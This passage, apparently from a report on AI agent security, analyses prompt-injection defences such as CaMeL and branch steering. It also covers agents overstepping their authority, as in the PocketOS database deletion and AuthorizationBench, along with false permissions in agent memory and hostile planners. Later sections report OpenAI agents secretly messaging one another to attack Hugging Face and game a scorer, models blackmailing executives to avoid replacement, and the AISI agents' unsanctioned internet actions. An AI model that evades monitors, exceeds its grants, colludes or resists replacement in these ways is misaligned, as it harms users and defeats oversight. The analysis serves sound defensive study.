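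CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success rate, but it completed only 60 of 450 tasks when nobody was attacking. If an undefended agent completed as few tasks and its attack success rate fell in proportion, that rate would drop from 17.0% to about 2.4%. Most of CaMeL's advantage could therefore come from completing so few tasks rather than from blocking attacks. This comparison is crude because the benchmark scores attacks and tasks separately, and an agent can fail at the task while still doing what the attacker wants.

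Zhang and colleagues do not explain the low utility, and they describe the defences as their own adaptations of published systems. One possible cause is that CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool results are available, so it needs information in advance about the form they will take. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL reached reasonable utility. With the added information and no policies switched on, CaMeL lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, compared with 82 points in the task-tampering tests. The 13.3% may therefore reflect one version of CaMeL, with one set of policies, more than the design.

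The researchers also tested a simpler defense, a prompt that tells the models which sources outrank which. For example, platform records outrank what buyers and sellers claim. With this prompt, average attack success fell to 8.9%, and utility without attacks was 99.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, attack success fell from 11.1% to 2.8%. The researchers caution that the prompt states the same ranking they used to construct the cases, so it may work less well elsewhere. It also relies on the model to apply the ranking.

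A monitor could enforce something similar by accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The purchase-order rule is close to this. Somebody would have to decide which source has that authority for each important argument.

### Steering the agent through its own plan

An attacker may not need to falsify an argument if the agent's plan has a branch that suits him. For example, the planner might write a program that pays an invoice immediately if it is a final demand, and otherwise puts it in Friday's batch, which the bookkeeper reviews. A supplier can then avoid the review by printing "final demand" on all his invoices, even though the planner wrote both branches itself and never read his invoice.

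Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and distinguish it from a violation of control-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select among the plan's branches but cannot add one. CaMeL provides this property, so the supplier could not add a payment to a stranger, but he could still choose the branch that skips the review.

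The term comes from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the dual-LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports what is there. A malicious page can make that model report something that sends the agent down the branch the attacker wants. Some of these attacks still worked after the researchers added further defences.

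Noninterference is stricter than control-flow integrity. If a stranger's text changes whether a trusted observer sees a payment today or on Friday, noninterference fails even though the agent followed its plan. LLMbda's theorem would therefore rule out this kind of steering, unless the program endorses the supplier's "final demand" as trusted. A plan that must react to an invoice's contents needs an endorsement of this kind.

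The main experiments in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* concern a different weakness. When one CaMeL agent passes work to another, it may copy untrusted text into the instructions it sends, and the second agent then treats that text as a trusted request. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded after the researchers gave instructions and data separate channels. These figures are averages across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks. The separate channels stopped untrusted text from becoming instructions in these tests, but the experiments did not measure branch steering, and the researchers did not enable any policies that might have limited it.

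Still, branch steering is limited to the paths in the plan. A plan with *n* yes-or-no tests and no loops has at most 2ⁿ paths, and an attacker who controls every answer can choose any path that those answers lead to. Because the planner writes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, a person or a program can look for the worst path before the plan runs. In the invoice plan, the worst path pays everything immediately without review. A careful reviewer would notice that the supplier's wording determines whether anyone checks the invoice, and would have the plan use the due date in the company's ledger instead.

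That review helps little if the plan has a branch for every tool. Garby and colleagues describe an AgentDojo task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policy checks off, the planner wrote a loop that read instructions from the file, with a branch for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could then use any of those tools. Two attacks succeeded this way, although separating the planner from the data normally prevents attacks of this kind.

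### Requests to do what a document says

The planner's loop was a reasonable response to the request. By asking the agent to obey a file, the user gave the file's author some of the agent's authority.

Milder versions of this request are common. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar. The agent can't do this unless the email influences the calendar. They call this the deepest open problem for defences that check actions, and note that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

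How much an outsider can gain depends on what the user's request leaves undecided. If the user asks the agent to add a meeting from an email, the sender can choose the title and time, and the worst result is probably a false entry that someone can delete. If the user asks it to pay the amount on an invoice, the supplier can choose any amount up to the payment limit. If the user asks it to follow the instructions in a file, the file's author can choose the action itself. A narrow grant is most useful in this last case, because little else restricts what the author can make the agent do.

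A strict information-flow policy can stop untrusted documents from deciding these things, but many tasks then fail. Garby and colleagues cite results for TypeGuard, which enforces such policies in the programming language Haskell. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers observe that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

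### Misleading text that a person acts on

An agent can also do harm without making a harmful tool call. Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to summarise bids from three suppliers. One bid falsely states that a competitor has lost its safety certificate. The summary repeats the claim, and the manager rejects the competitor. She does this on her own authority, so a monitor that checks the agent's actions has no unauthorised action to block.

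Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on actions don't cover such cases and that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude them from its goals. They expect the problem to grow as agents write more of the text that people act on.

In 38 of the 90 cases in the task-tampering benchmark, the harm lay in text the agent wrote, such as an email or a note on a dispute. Without a defence, attacks on these cases succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% where the harm lay in an action or a discrete value such as an amount. The difference is within the margin of error. But a monitor has no test for a paragraph as simple as comparing an amount with a limit.

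Labels could help the manager a little. If the software showed that the statement about the certificate came from a rival bidder, she could discount it or look it up. However, a model's summary inherits the labels of everything the model read, so its labels would show only that it drew on all three bids. The software would have to process each bid separately to show her which one contained the claim.

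### Whether four systems share one limit

Garby and colleagues argue that the attacks that remain on AgentDojo probably reveal a limit of information-flow defences in general, not a weakness of any one design, because four independent systems are left with the same cases. In their own tests, the only attack that succeeded was the one in which the user tells the agent to follow payment instructions in a file that the attacker has replaced. This was also one of two successful attacks that CaMeL's designers recorded. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because it looks for particular words in the output. According to Garby and colleagues, quoted reviews also explain the only attack that succeeded against TACIT, and one of two that FIDES's designers set aside as outside the scope of their policies.

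The four systems agree less than this suggests, because neither of the two cases appears in all of their results. LLMbda's agent attempted only banking tasks, so it never encountered the hotel reviews. TACIT ran on all four of AgentDojo's settings and the file attack did not succeed against it, but it faced each attack only once per model. The systems also share a benchmark, so the cases they have in common partly reflect what the benchmark contains. The hotel case is also partly a scoring problem, because quoting a review the user wants to read may do no harm.

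The file attack does support a more limited claim, that a monitor can't separate the genuine file from the attacker's replacement if it decides only by the action and the labels on the data behind it. Both files carry the label "untrusted file", so the monitor has to allow both payments or refuse both. This is why removing endorsement from LLMbda's agent stopped the attack but also kept it from completing some legitimate tasks. Tracking the same labels more carefully would not change this.

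More information might let the monitor tell the two versions apart. If the file system records that a stranger replaced the file, the two versions can have different labels. If the person who normally writes the instructions signs them, the monitor can reject an unsigned copy. With a list of known payees, the monitor would block a payment to a new account. The limit applies to a monitor that knows only what the labels record, but one that can consult other sources can detect more.

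Signatures and edit histories don't expose a false statement written by someone authorized to write it. A supplier who inflates his own invoice can still sign it correctly. To catch him, the company needs evidence from another source, such as a purchase order.

### Meta's support assistant

In each of these attacks, the outsider worked through material that the agent read or through another agent, but an outsider can also ask the agent directly. An opinion article, Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, describes how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts in 2026, including a dormant White House account from the Obama years. They asked Meta's AI support assistant to attach an email address they controlled to somebody else's account, then requested a password reset to that address. They used a VPN, which disguises a user's location,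 to get past a geographical check. According to the article, the attack lasted about six weeks. The article also reports that Meta confirmed the assistant had behaved as designed, and that a separate part of the system, which should have verified that the address belonged to the account, never ran.

The attackers were the users, so they didn't hide instructions in a document. CaMeL and similar designs trust the user's request, so they would have given these requests the label that permits an action. These labels don't establish whether the person typing owns the account.

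Stack Overflow blames the missing check and argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. It proposes a function that changes an account's recovery address only if the logged-in user owns the account. The user's identity comes from the session, so nothing typed in the chat can alter it.

If the article is right, the assistant's authority was too broad, because it could in effect change the recovery address of any account, although each conversation concerned only one. Meta could have given each conversation a capability to a single account, and only after verifying the person. The assistant could not then have done what the attackers asked, however they phrased it. Because removing authority that the task didn't need would have prevented the harm, this case is closer to OWASP's "excessive agency" category than to its "tool misuse" category.

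The proposed fix doesn't address the many people who ask for help with an account after losing access to it, and so have no logged-in session. The company must then judge ownership from other evidence, such as a code sent to the old address or an identity document. A thief may have stolen or forged that evidence, so a narrow grant can still go to the wrong person. But the thief would need convincing evidence for each account, whereas in this case he apparently only had to ask.

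The assistant's judgement may also have been poor. The article suggests that a human support worker would have become suspicious when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. Some would have, but others get talked into such changes. A more suspicious model would probably have refused some of the requests, but the attackers had about six weeks to try different wording on thousands of accounts and needed only some attempts to succeed.

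The article observes that many organisations never wrote their authorisation rules into software because they relied on a person to notice when something was wrong. That fits the altered invoice, since a bookkeeper might have noticed that the paper cost four times as much as it should. It fits Meta less well because, by the article's own account, somebody there had foreseen the need to verify the address and had assigned the job to part of the system. The assistant could change the address even though that part never ran, so the check evidently didn't meet the requirement that a reference monitor be impossible to skip.

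## Mistakes and overreach with no attacker

Agents also misuse their authority without an attacker. An agent may choose a destructive way to fix a small problem, or go further than its user asked because the extra step looked useful. A widely reported example is a deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

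### The PocketOS deletion

Most of the public detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a little over 30 hours afterwards. By his account, a coding agent was doing routine work on Friday 24 April in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

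To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says that nobody at the company knew it also allowed every other operation Railway offers, and that Railway gave no warning when they created it. The agent used the token to delete the production database with one `volumeDelete` request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

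Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway's account contradicts Techzine's earlier report that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data.

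Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups. Its staff had already seen this problem in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum in which a customer reports losing a volume on 13 April and an employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. PocketOS's recovery therefore went beyond what Railway's documentation promised.

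When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is generated text and may not describe what led to the deletion. If it is accurate, the agent was wrong about what its request would affect. Nothing enforced the instruction it quoted, which was only text in the model's input.

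### What a narrower token would have changed

The deletion request carried a valid token, although Mondaq's legal commentary describes it as a single "unauthenticated" command. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from any script. In that narrow sense this was authorised misuse. But an agent fixing a staging credential doesn't need the right to delete a production database, and without that right it could not have done this damage. Mondaq reaches a similar conclusion and lists over-privileged credentials first among the failures.

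Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token has full control. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace and one project, and says a project token can be restricted to a single environment. PocketOS had the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

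Abdelwahab and Crane may both be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, while Crane also wanted to limit what they can do. If a project token allows every operation in its environment, a token for managing production domains could still delete the production database. Preventing that would require limiting the token by operation as well.

The agent was also using a token that nobody had given it for this task. It could read the token because it was stored in a file on the user's machine, where the agent was working. That is ambient authority, and like Miller's "Swiss numbers", such a token works for anyone who has it. The database would have survived if the token could only manage domains, or if the agent could reach only staging's files and credentials. The incident is therefore better evidence for narrower grants than for their limits. With access to staging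 alone, the agent might still have deleted the staging volume, but the rental firms would probably never have noticed.

### A clean-up that deleted the original

In another incident, reported in March 2026, the agent's job included deleting things. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes moving the website of a newer project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did the work with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure to match a written description.

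Grigorev also used Terraform for the course platform. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says its application, database, containers and domain records were all set up that way. Tom's Hardware reports that he had the new site share this infrastructure because a second setup did not seem worth the trouble or cost. Claude had advised against sharing.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that led the software to mix up real resources with ones that were safe to delete. The agent was meant to clean up duplicates but erased the live system. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records that the backups were also deleted. Grigorev later got the database restored.

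Removing a duplicate takes the same kind of command as removing the original. As Grigorev had set up the task, the agent needed permission to delete in order to do the clean-up, and that permission also covered the destructive command. A monitor that relied on the same mistaken information about the infrastructure would have approved the command.

He could have given each site separate infrastructure, so that the agent could work on one without being able to touch the other. He could also have added a rule protecting the production database by name, since the migration didn't require deleting it. Rootly concludes from the interview that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. But an agent confined to the new site could still have deleted the wrong thing there.

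### A benchmark built from 44 real cases

We can't tell from individual incidents which circumstances lead agents to overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a benchmark for studying this. The team, which is not the one behind the task-tampering benchmark, collected 44 documented cases from forums, social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. In each case, an agent went beyond its user's instructions although neither the user nor the agent was malicious.

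Each case becomes a contract,

*A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*),

where *I* is the user's instruction, *C* the criteria for completing the task, and *O* a list of actions outside the authorisation, taken from the original case. A run exceeds its authorisation if the agent does anything in *O*, whether or not it finishes the task and whether or not anyone is harmed. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. In one run, the agent posted a reply from the user's account that included sensitive code, then reported the right fix. The run counts as both complete and out of authorisation.

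Language models turned the 44 cases into tasks with simulated mail, files and other services, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the harm that overstepping would cause, or the pressure on the agent. The pressures fall into 14 kinds. Twelve are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an instruction that no longer applies, or a forbidden route that takes fewer steps than the permitted one. The two malicious kinds are text that directly orders a forbidden action and a forged policy or approval.

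Every task can be completed without overstepping, but the test software doesn't block the forbidden actions. The agent can consult a simulated user, who refuses any forbidden action it proposes but never volunteers where the limits are.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of the 286 tasks with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The last two columns of the table cover only 87 matched pairs of tasks, where one task in each pair involves ordinary pressure and the other malicious pressure.

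| Model | Tasks completed | Exceeded authorisation, all tasks | Under ordinary pressure | Under malicious pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | 92.2% | 19.2% | 23.5% | 17.6% |

Ordinary pressure led to more overstepping than malicious text did for every model, although the difference for GLM 5.3 was not statistically significant. The malicious texts, like AgentDojo's, were fixed in advance, so this result doesn't show that ordinary circumstances are more dangerous than attackers in general.

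More reasoning made no difference overall. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overstepping fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Higher stakes didn't clearly make agents more careful either. This was tested with 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, defined broadly enough to include losing money or data. The rate was 17.9% with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be chance.

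Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents that ask may be more careful in other ways. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first forbidden action.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks "can expect one of them" to go beyond what the user authorised. The data don't support this for everyday work, because every task was built around a known failure and included pressure to repeat it. On the other hand, the judges looked only for the actions listed in *O*, so they missed any other overstepping.

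The 19.2% rate was also measured on agents whose software allowed the forbidden actions. A narrower grant would stop some of these actions. For example, the agent with the compilation error needed to read the forum but not to post there. In another task, the user asks the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. One agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but the language model that judged the runs did not. This agent needed permission to write to the booking agent, so a grant could prevent the extra detail only by restricting the message's contents.

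### False permissions in an agent's memory

An agent may also overstep because it has lost track of what it is allowed to do. In February 2026, an email agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review. The software had dropped the instruction to confirm before acting when it condensed a long conversation. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites this case and studies how an agent's stored notes come to contain permissions that nobody gave. These errors need no attacker, whereas Fei and colleagues' tests involved a forged landlord's notice that survived compaction.

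The benchmark EAL-Bench splits the agent into two models. A "writer" model reads a company's messages and keeps a memory of who may do what. An "executor" model later receives a request and that memory, but not the original messages, and decides whether to carry out the request. Ordinary code works out the right answer from the valid approvals and keeps it in a ledger that neither model can see.

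In one example, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a routine entry in the company's business software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry doesn't authorize anything, but the writer, the component that updates the stored permission, copies its wording into that permission. When a $6,000 order for reception refreshments arrives, the stored permission covers it, so the executor places the order.

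Let *F* mean that the memory wrongly shows a request as authorised, and *G* that the executor carries it out. For unauthorised requests, the chance that both happen is

P(*F* and *G*) = P(*F*) × P(*G* | *F*).

Cerruti and colleagues measured the two factors separately, using seven writers and two executors on tasks in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. The first factor depends heavily on how the writer maintains the memory. The table shows the resulting actions, averaged over the three fields:

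| How the writer maintains memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated after each batch of messages | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated after each batch | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| The same, rebuilt from the full history every three batches | 4.3% | 96.0% |

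When memory is updated step by step, each update uses only the previous memory and the new messages, so an early mistake tends to stay in the memory. Structured records did worst with this kind of updating. In finance, they contained a false permission for 45.4% of unauthorised requests. However, code can compare structured records with the ledger.

To measure the second factor, Cerruti and colleagues took 390 trials in which the memory held a false permission and replayed each one, changing only the memory. The executor carried out the unauthorised request in 386 trials with the faulty memory and in one with the memory corrected to match the ledger, so the false permission was the cause in nearly every case. But the researchers had chosen executors that made no errors when their memory was correct, and gave them no way to check the original messages. An executor that could check them might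 catch some of the false permissions.

The errors arose in two main ways. Writers often treated a colleague's restatement of an old permission as a new permission. In purchasing histories that differed only in how often a colleague restated the old permission, false permissions affected 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements and 17.5% with two. In cybersecurity, the more common problem was that an update failed to save, so a withdrawn permission stayed in force.

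Because the causes differ, the same remedy can help in one field and do harm in another. Telling writers to record only permissions from an authorised approver cut unauthorised actions in finance from 45.9% to 11.8%. In cybersecurity it raised them from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more updates failed to save. Rebuilding the memory helped in all three fields, but it could triple the text the writer had to process, and the benefit didn't always last. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

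Writers also treated the agent's own activity log as evidence of permission. When the researchers added a line to the history for each action the executor took or declined, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with four when the added lines had neutral content. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the share of legitimate requests that executors carried out fell by 14.3 points, which suggests that the clutter damaged valid records too.

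Models also make mistakes when no memory is involved. When Cerruti and colleagues gave a model the full history and no memory, it still carried out 43 of 128 unauthorised requests in cybersecurity and 25 of 192 in finance.

A false permission does damage here because the executor's tools accept any order. If the purchasing tool checked each order against the ledger, the caterer's order would fail whatever the memory contained. A company that keeps its grants outside the model, as capability discipline requires, therefore avoids much of this problem. But somebody has to enter each new permission and withdrawal in a form that code can read, and in most offices these arrive as ordinary messages. In one experiment, the writer only had to extract each change, and ordinary code maintained the record. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%,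 mainly because the writer missed changes.

### How often this happens

Nobody has a good figure for how often agents cause harm without an attacker. The largest count is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, which examined more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage to businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, no outside attacker was involved. The damage included deleted databases, unauthorised financial operations and runaway spending on software services.

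If Cyera's checks were sound, such failures happen in real businesses and aren't confined to a few famous cases. But the count of 188 can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents performed over the same period. Publicity also distorts the count. A deleted database makes news, while a company that loses an afternoon's work to an agent has little reason to tell anyone. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* that "many more incidents" are unfolding quietly, which is plausible, but he gives no figures.

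According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of organisations in one survey had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In the Alliance's second survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), about two thirds reported an agent-related incident in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The two incident figures are quite different although the questions were similar, and neither figure separates accidents from attacks.

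Even an accurate survey of this kind would reveal little about the risk of a single task. If each task has a probability *p* of causing an incident and a company's agents perform *n* independent tasks in a year, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A company whose agents run 1,000 tasks, each with a one in 1,000 risk of an incident, has a 63% chance of at least one incident. So does a company whose agents run 100,000 tasks with a risk of one in 100,000 each. The two companies are equally likely to report an incident in the survey, although the second company's agents are a hundred times as reliable on each task.

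The firms behind these figures also sell remedies. Cyera offers a product called Agent Guardian, and two security vendors, Zenity and Token Security, commissioned the surveys. This gives the firms a reason to define an incident broadly, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

Cloud providers can measure a rate more easily because they can count both the actions and the reversals. Now that Railway delays deletions made through its API, it could publish the share that customers undo within 48 hours. Some of those reversals would be changes of mind, and Railway couldn't always tell an agent's request from a script's, but the figure would at least be based on a known number of deletions.

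## When the agent itself pursues a harmful aim

A company can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes by counting them, as Railway could count reversed deletions. Counting helps less if the planner is pursuing a harmful aim, because the planner can behave well for months and choose when to cause harm. It can also look for the most harmful sequence of actions that the monitor allows, which a mistaken agent would reach only by accident.

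The ceiling from the worst-case formula still holds, at $100,000 for each of the payments agent's five-day grants. What changes is how near to the ceiling the loss is likely to be. Let *m* be the average loss when the agent is only making mistakes, and *ε* the chance that it uses a grant for a harmful aim. If a hostile planner always takes the maximum,

E[*L*] = (1 − *ε*)*m* + *εW*(*G*).

Suppose that duplicate payments cost $200 per grant on average and that *ε* is 1%. The expected loss per grant is then $198 + $1,000 = $1,198, and more than four fifths of it comes from the hostile case. Yet the company has a 37% chance of seeing no hostile case in 100 grants, or about two years of work. It would then estimate from its records that the agent costs $200 a week.

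That calculation treats grants as independent, but copies of a model share the same training. A harmful aim that came from training could therefore appear in many copies at once, whereas ordinary mistakes tend to average out. Testing may not reveal such an aim, because an agent that can tell test invoices from real ones could handle 300 test invoices perfectly and still misuse its authority later.

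### Miller's argument about malicious code

The difference between a mistaken planner and a hostile one also matters for systems such as CaMeL, in which the planner writes a program. Mark Miller, whose work on permission and authority came up earlier, raised this soon after CaMeL appeared, in the mailing-list thread *Capabilities and prompt injection* (Karp, 2025). In what he called a "brief cursory reaction", he wrote that CaMeL's tags did not resemble capabilities in his sense and sounded more like taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows the mark through a program.

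Miller thought taint tracking was probably a good technique for a model that is merely fallible and innocently writes exploitable code. But he denied that it gives a hard guarantee, because a fallible coder might write anything a malicious one would, even if the probability is tiny. Stopping malicious code would take something like full information-flow control, which tracks every way one value can influence another. Code that passed such a check would be safe in this respect, but Miller expected "a vast loss of precision", meaning that the checker would reject too much correct code, unless the model had been trained to write code that passes.

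LLMbda, which came later, supports the first half of the argument. A secret can escape CaMeL through a skipped step, and an honest planner would seldom write code that leaks this way, but a hostile one could do it on purpose. Garby and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every program in their language, including model-generated code, so a hostile author can't get around the labels by writing cleverer code.

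The second half of Miller's prediction looks too pessimistic, at least on the small test available. LLMbda's agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, though some of that success depended on letting the agent endorse untrusted data. LLMbda checks labels while a program runs, so it stops only the runs that reach a forbidden flow. Miller's prediction may fit better for checkers that approve programs in advance, because they must reject any program that might leak in some run. LLMbda's agent can also rehearse its program on artificial data, which gives it some of the practice Miller thought a model would need.

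Endorsement is riskier when the planner is hostile. A hostile planner that can endorse data freely could relabel a stranger's account number as trusted, so someone other than the planner has to decide where endorsement is allowed.

The theorem also does not rule out a hostile planner paying an approved supplier $5,000 for nothing, just as it does not rule out a planner paying every invoice twice. The company could label everything the planner writes as untrusted, but a rule that requires a trusted recipient would then block payments to every recipient the planner chose.

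### Limits on each agent and limits on the group

If *n* agents each have a budget of *B*, together they can spend *nB*. The fifty purchasing agents described earlier reached ten times what their company tolerated because they all reacted to the same price rise. Agents with a common aim could do the same without a price rise. Ten payments agents with a ceiling of $100,000 each could take $1 million. A shared ledger that refuses payments once the group has spent *C* limits the total to the smaller of *nB* and *C*.

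An agent that can create helpers can increase *n* by itself. It isn't enough to require that each helper's budget be no larger than its creator's. If every agent creates *k* helpers and this continues for *d* generations, the group can spend

*B*(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ).

If an agent with budget *B* gives three helpers a budget of *B* each, and each helper does the same, the total is 13 times the original budget. To keep the total at *B*, each agent must divide its budget so that what it keeps and what it hands out add up to no more than it had.

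Adding up budgets still doesn't account for harm from combining tools. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can send mail, this separation protects the records only if the first agent can't pass text to the second.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found a way to pass text to each other and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

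OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, and each agent was meant to work alone. But the agents all installed software through a shared service, and permission to install software was enough to let them leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agents had the authority to talk to one another, although nobody had given them permission to do it.

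Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

The group reached some goals that its members probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for members with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. A limit on each agent does little to prevent this, because an agent about to run out can still spend what it has left on the group's project.

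When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. This is strong evidence against treating copies of a model as independent risks. If each agent had decided separately, with a 1% chance of joining, about five would have joined.

The case is weaker evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, though one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

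### Misuse within a grant and actions beyond it

Most recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, involve agents doing things nobody had authorised. They are mainly evidence about whether enforcement works, but a hostile payments agent can do harm even when enforcement works.

Anthropic's 2025 experiments were closer to the payments case. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and let them send email. In some scenarios, the company planned to replace the model or changed its goals, and some models blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents. The models had permission to send email, so a check on permissions alone would have allowed the messages. But Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The experiments showed that models could misuse authority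 they were given, but did not measure how often they would in normal work.

A newer example comes from Anthropic's review of its models' conduct in 2026. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. An agent that runs a shop needs the right to set prices. If its grant allows any price from $8 to $12, a $12 price passes the check whether the agent based it on costs or agreed it with a competitor. A grant could forbid messages to competitors, but the agent might still follow their published prices.

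The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case that is harder to classify. In July 2026, AISI ran an exercise 122 times with seven models, asking agents to hack into simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

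No agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI (2026) adds that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The agents' actions therefore went beyond the task AISI intended but stayed within the network access it had given them. Limiting the connection to approved download sites would probably have prevented most of these actions, so this is largely a case of excessive agency.

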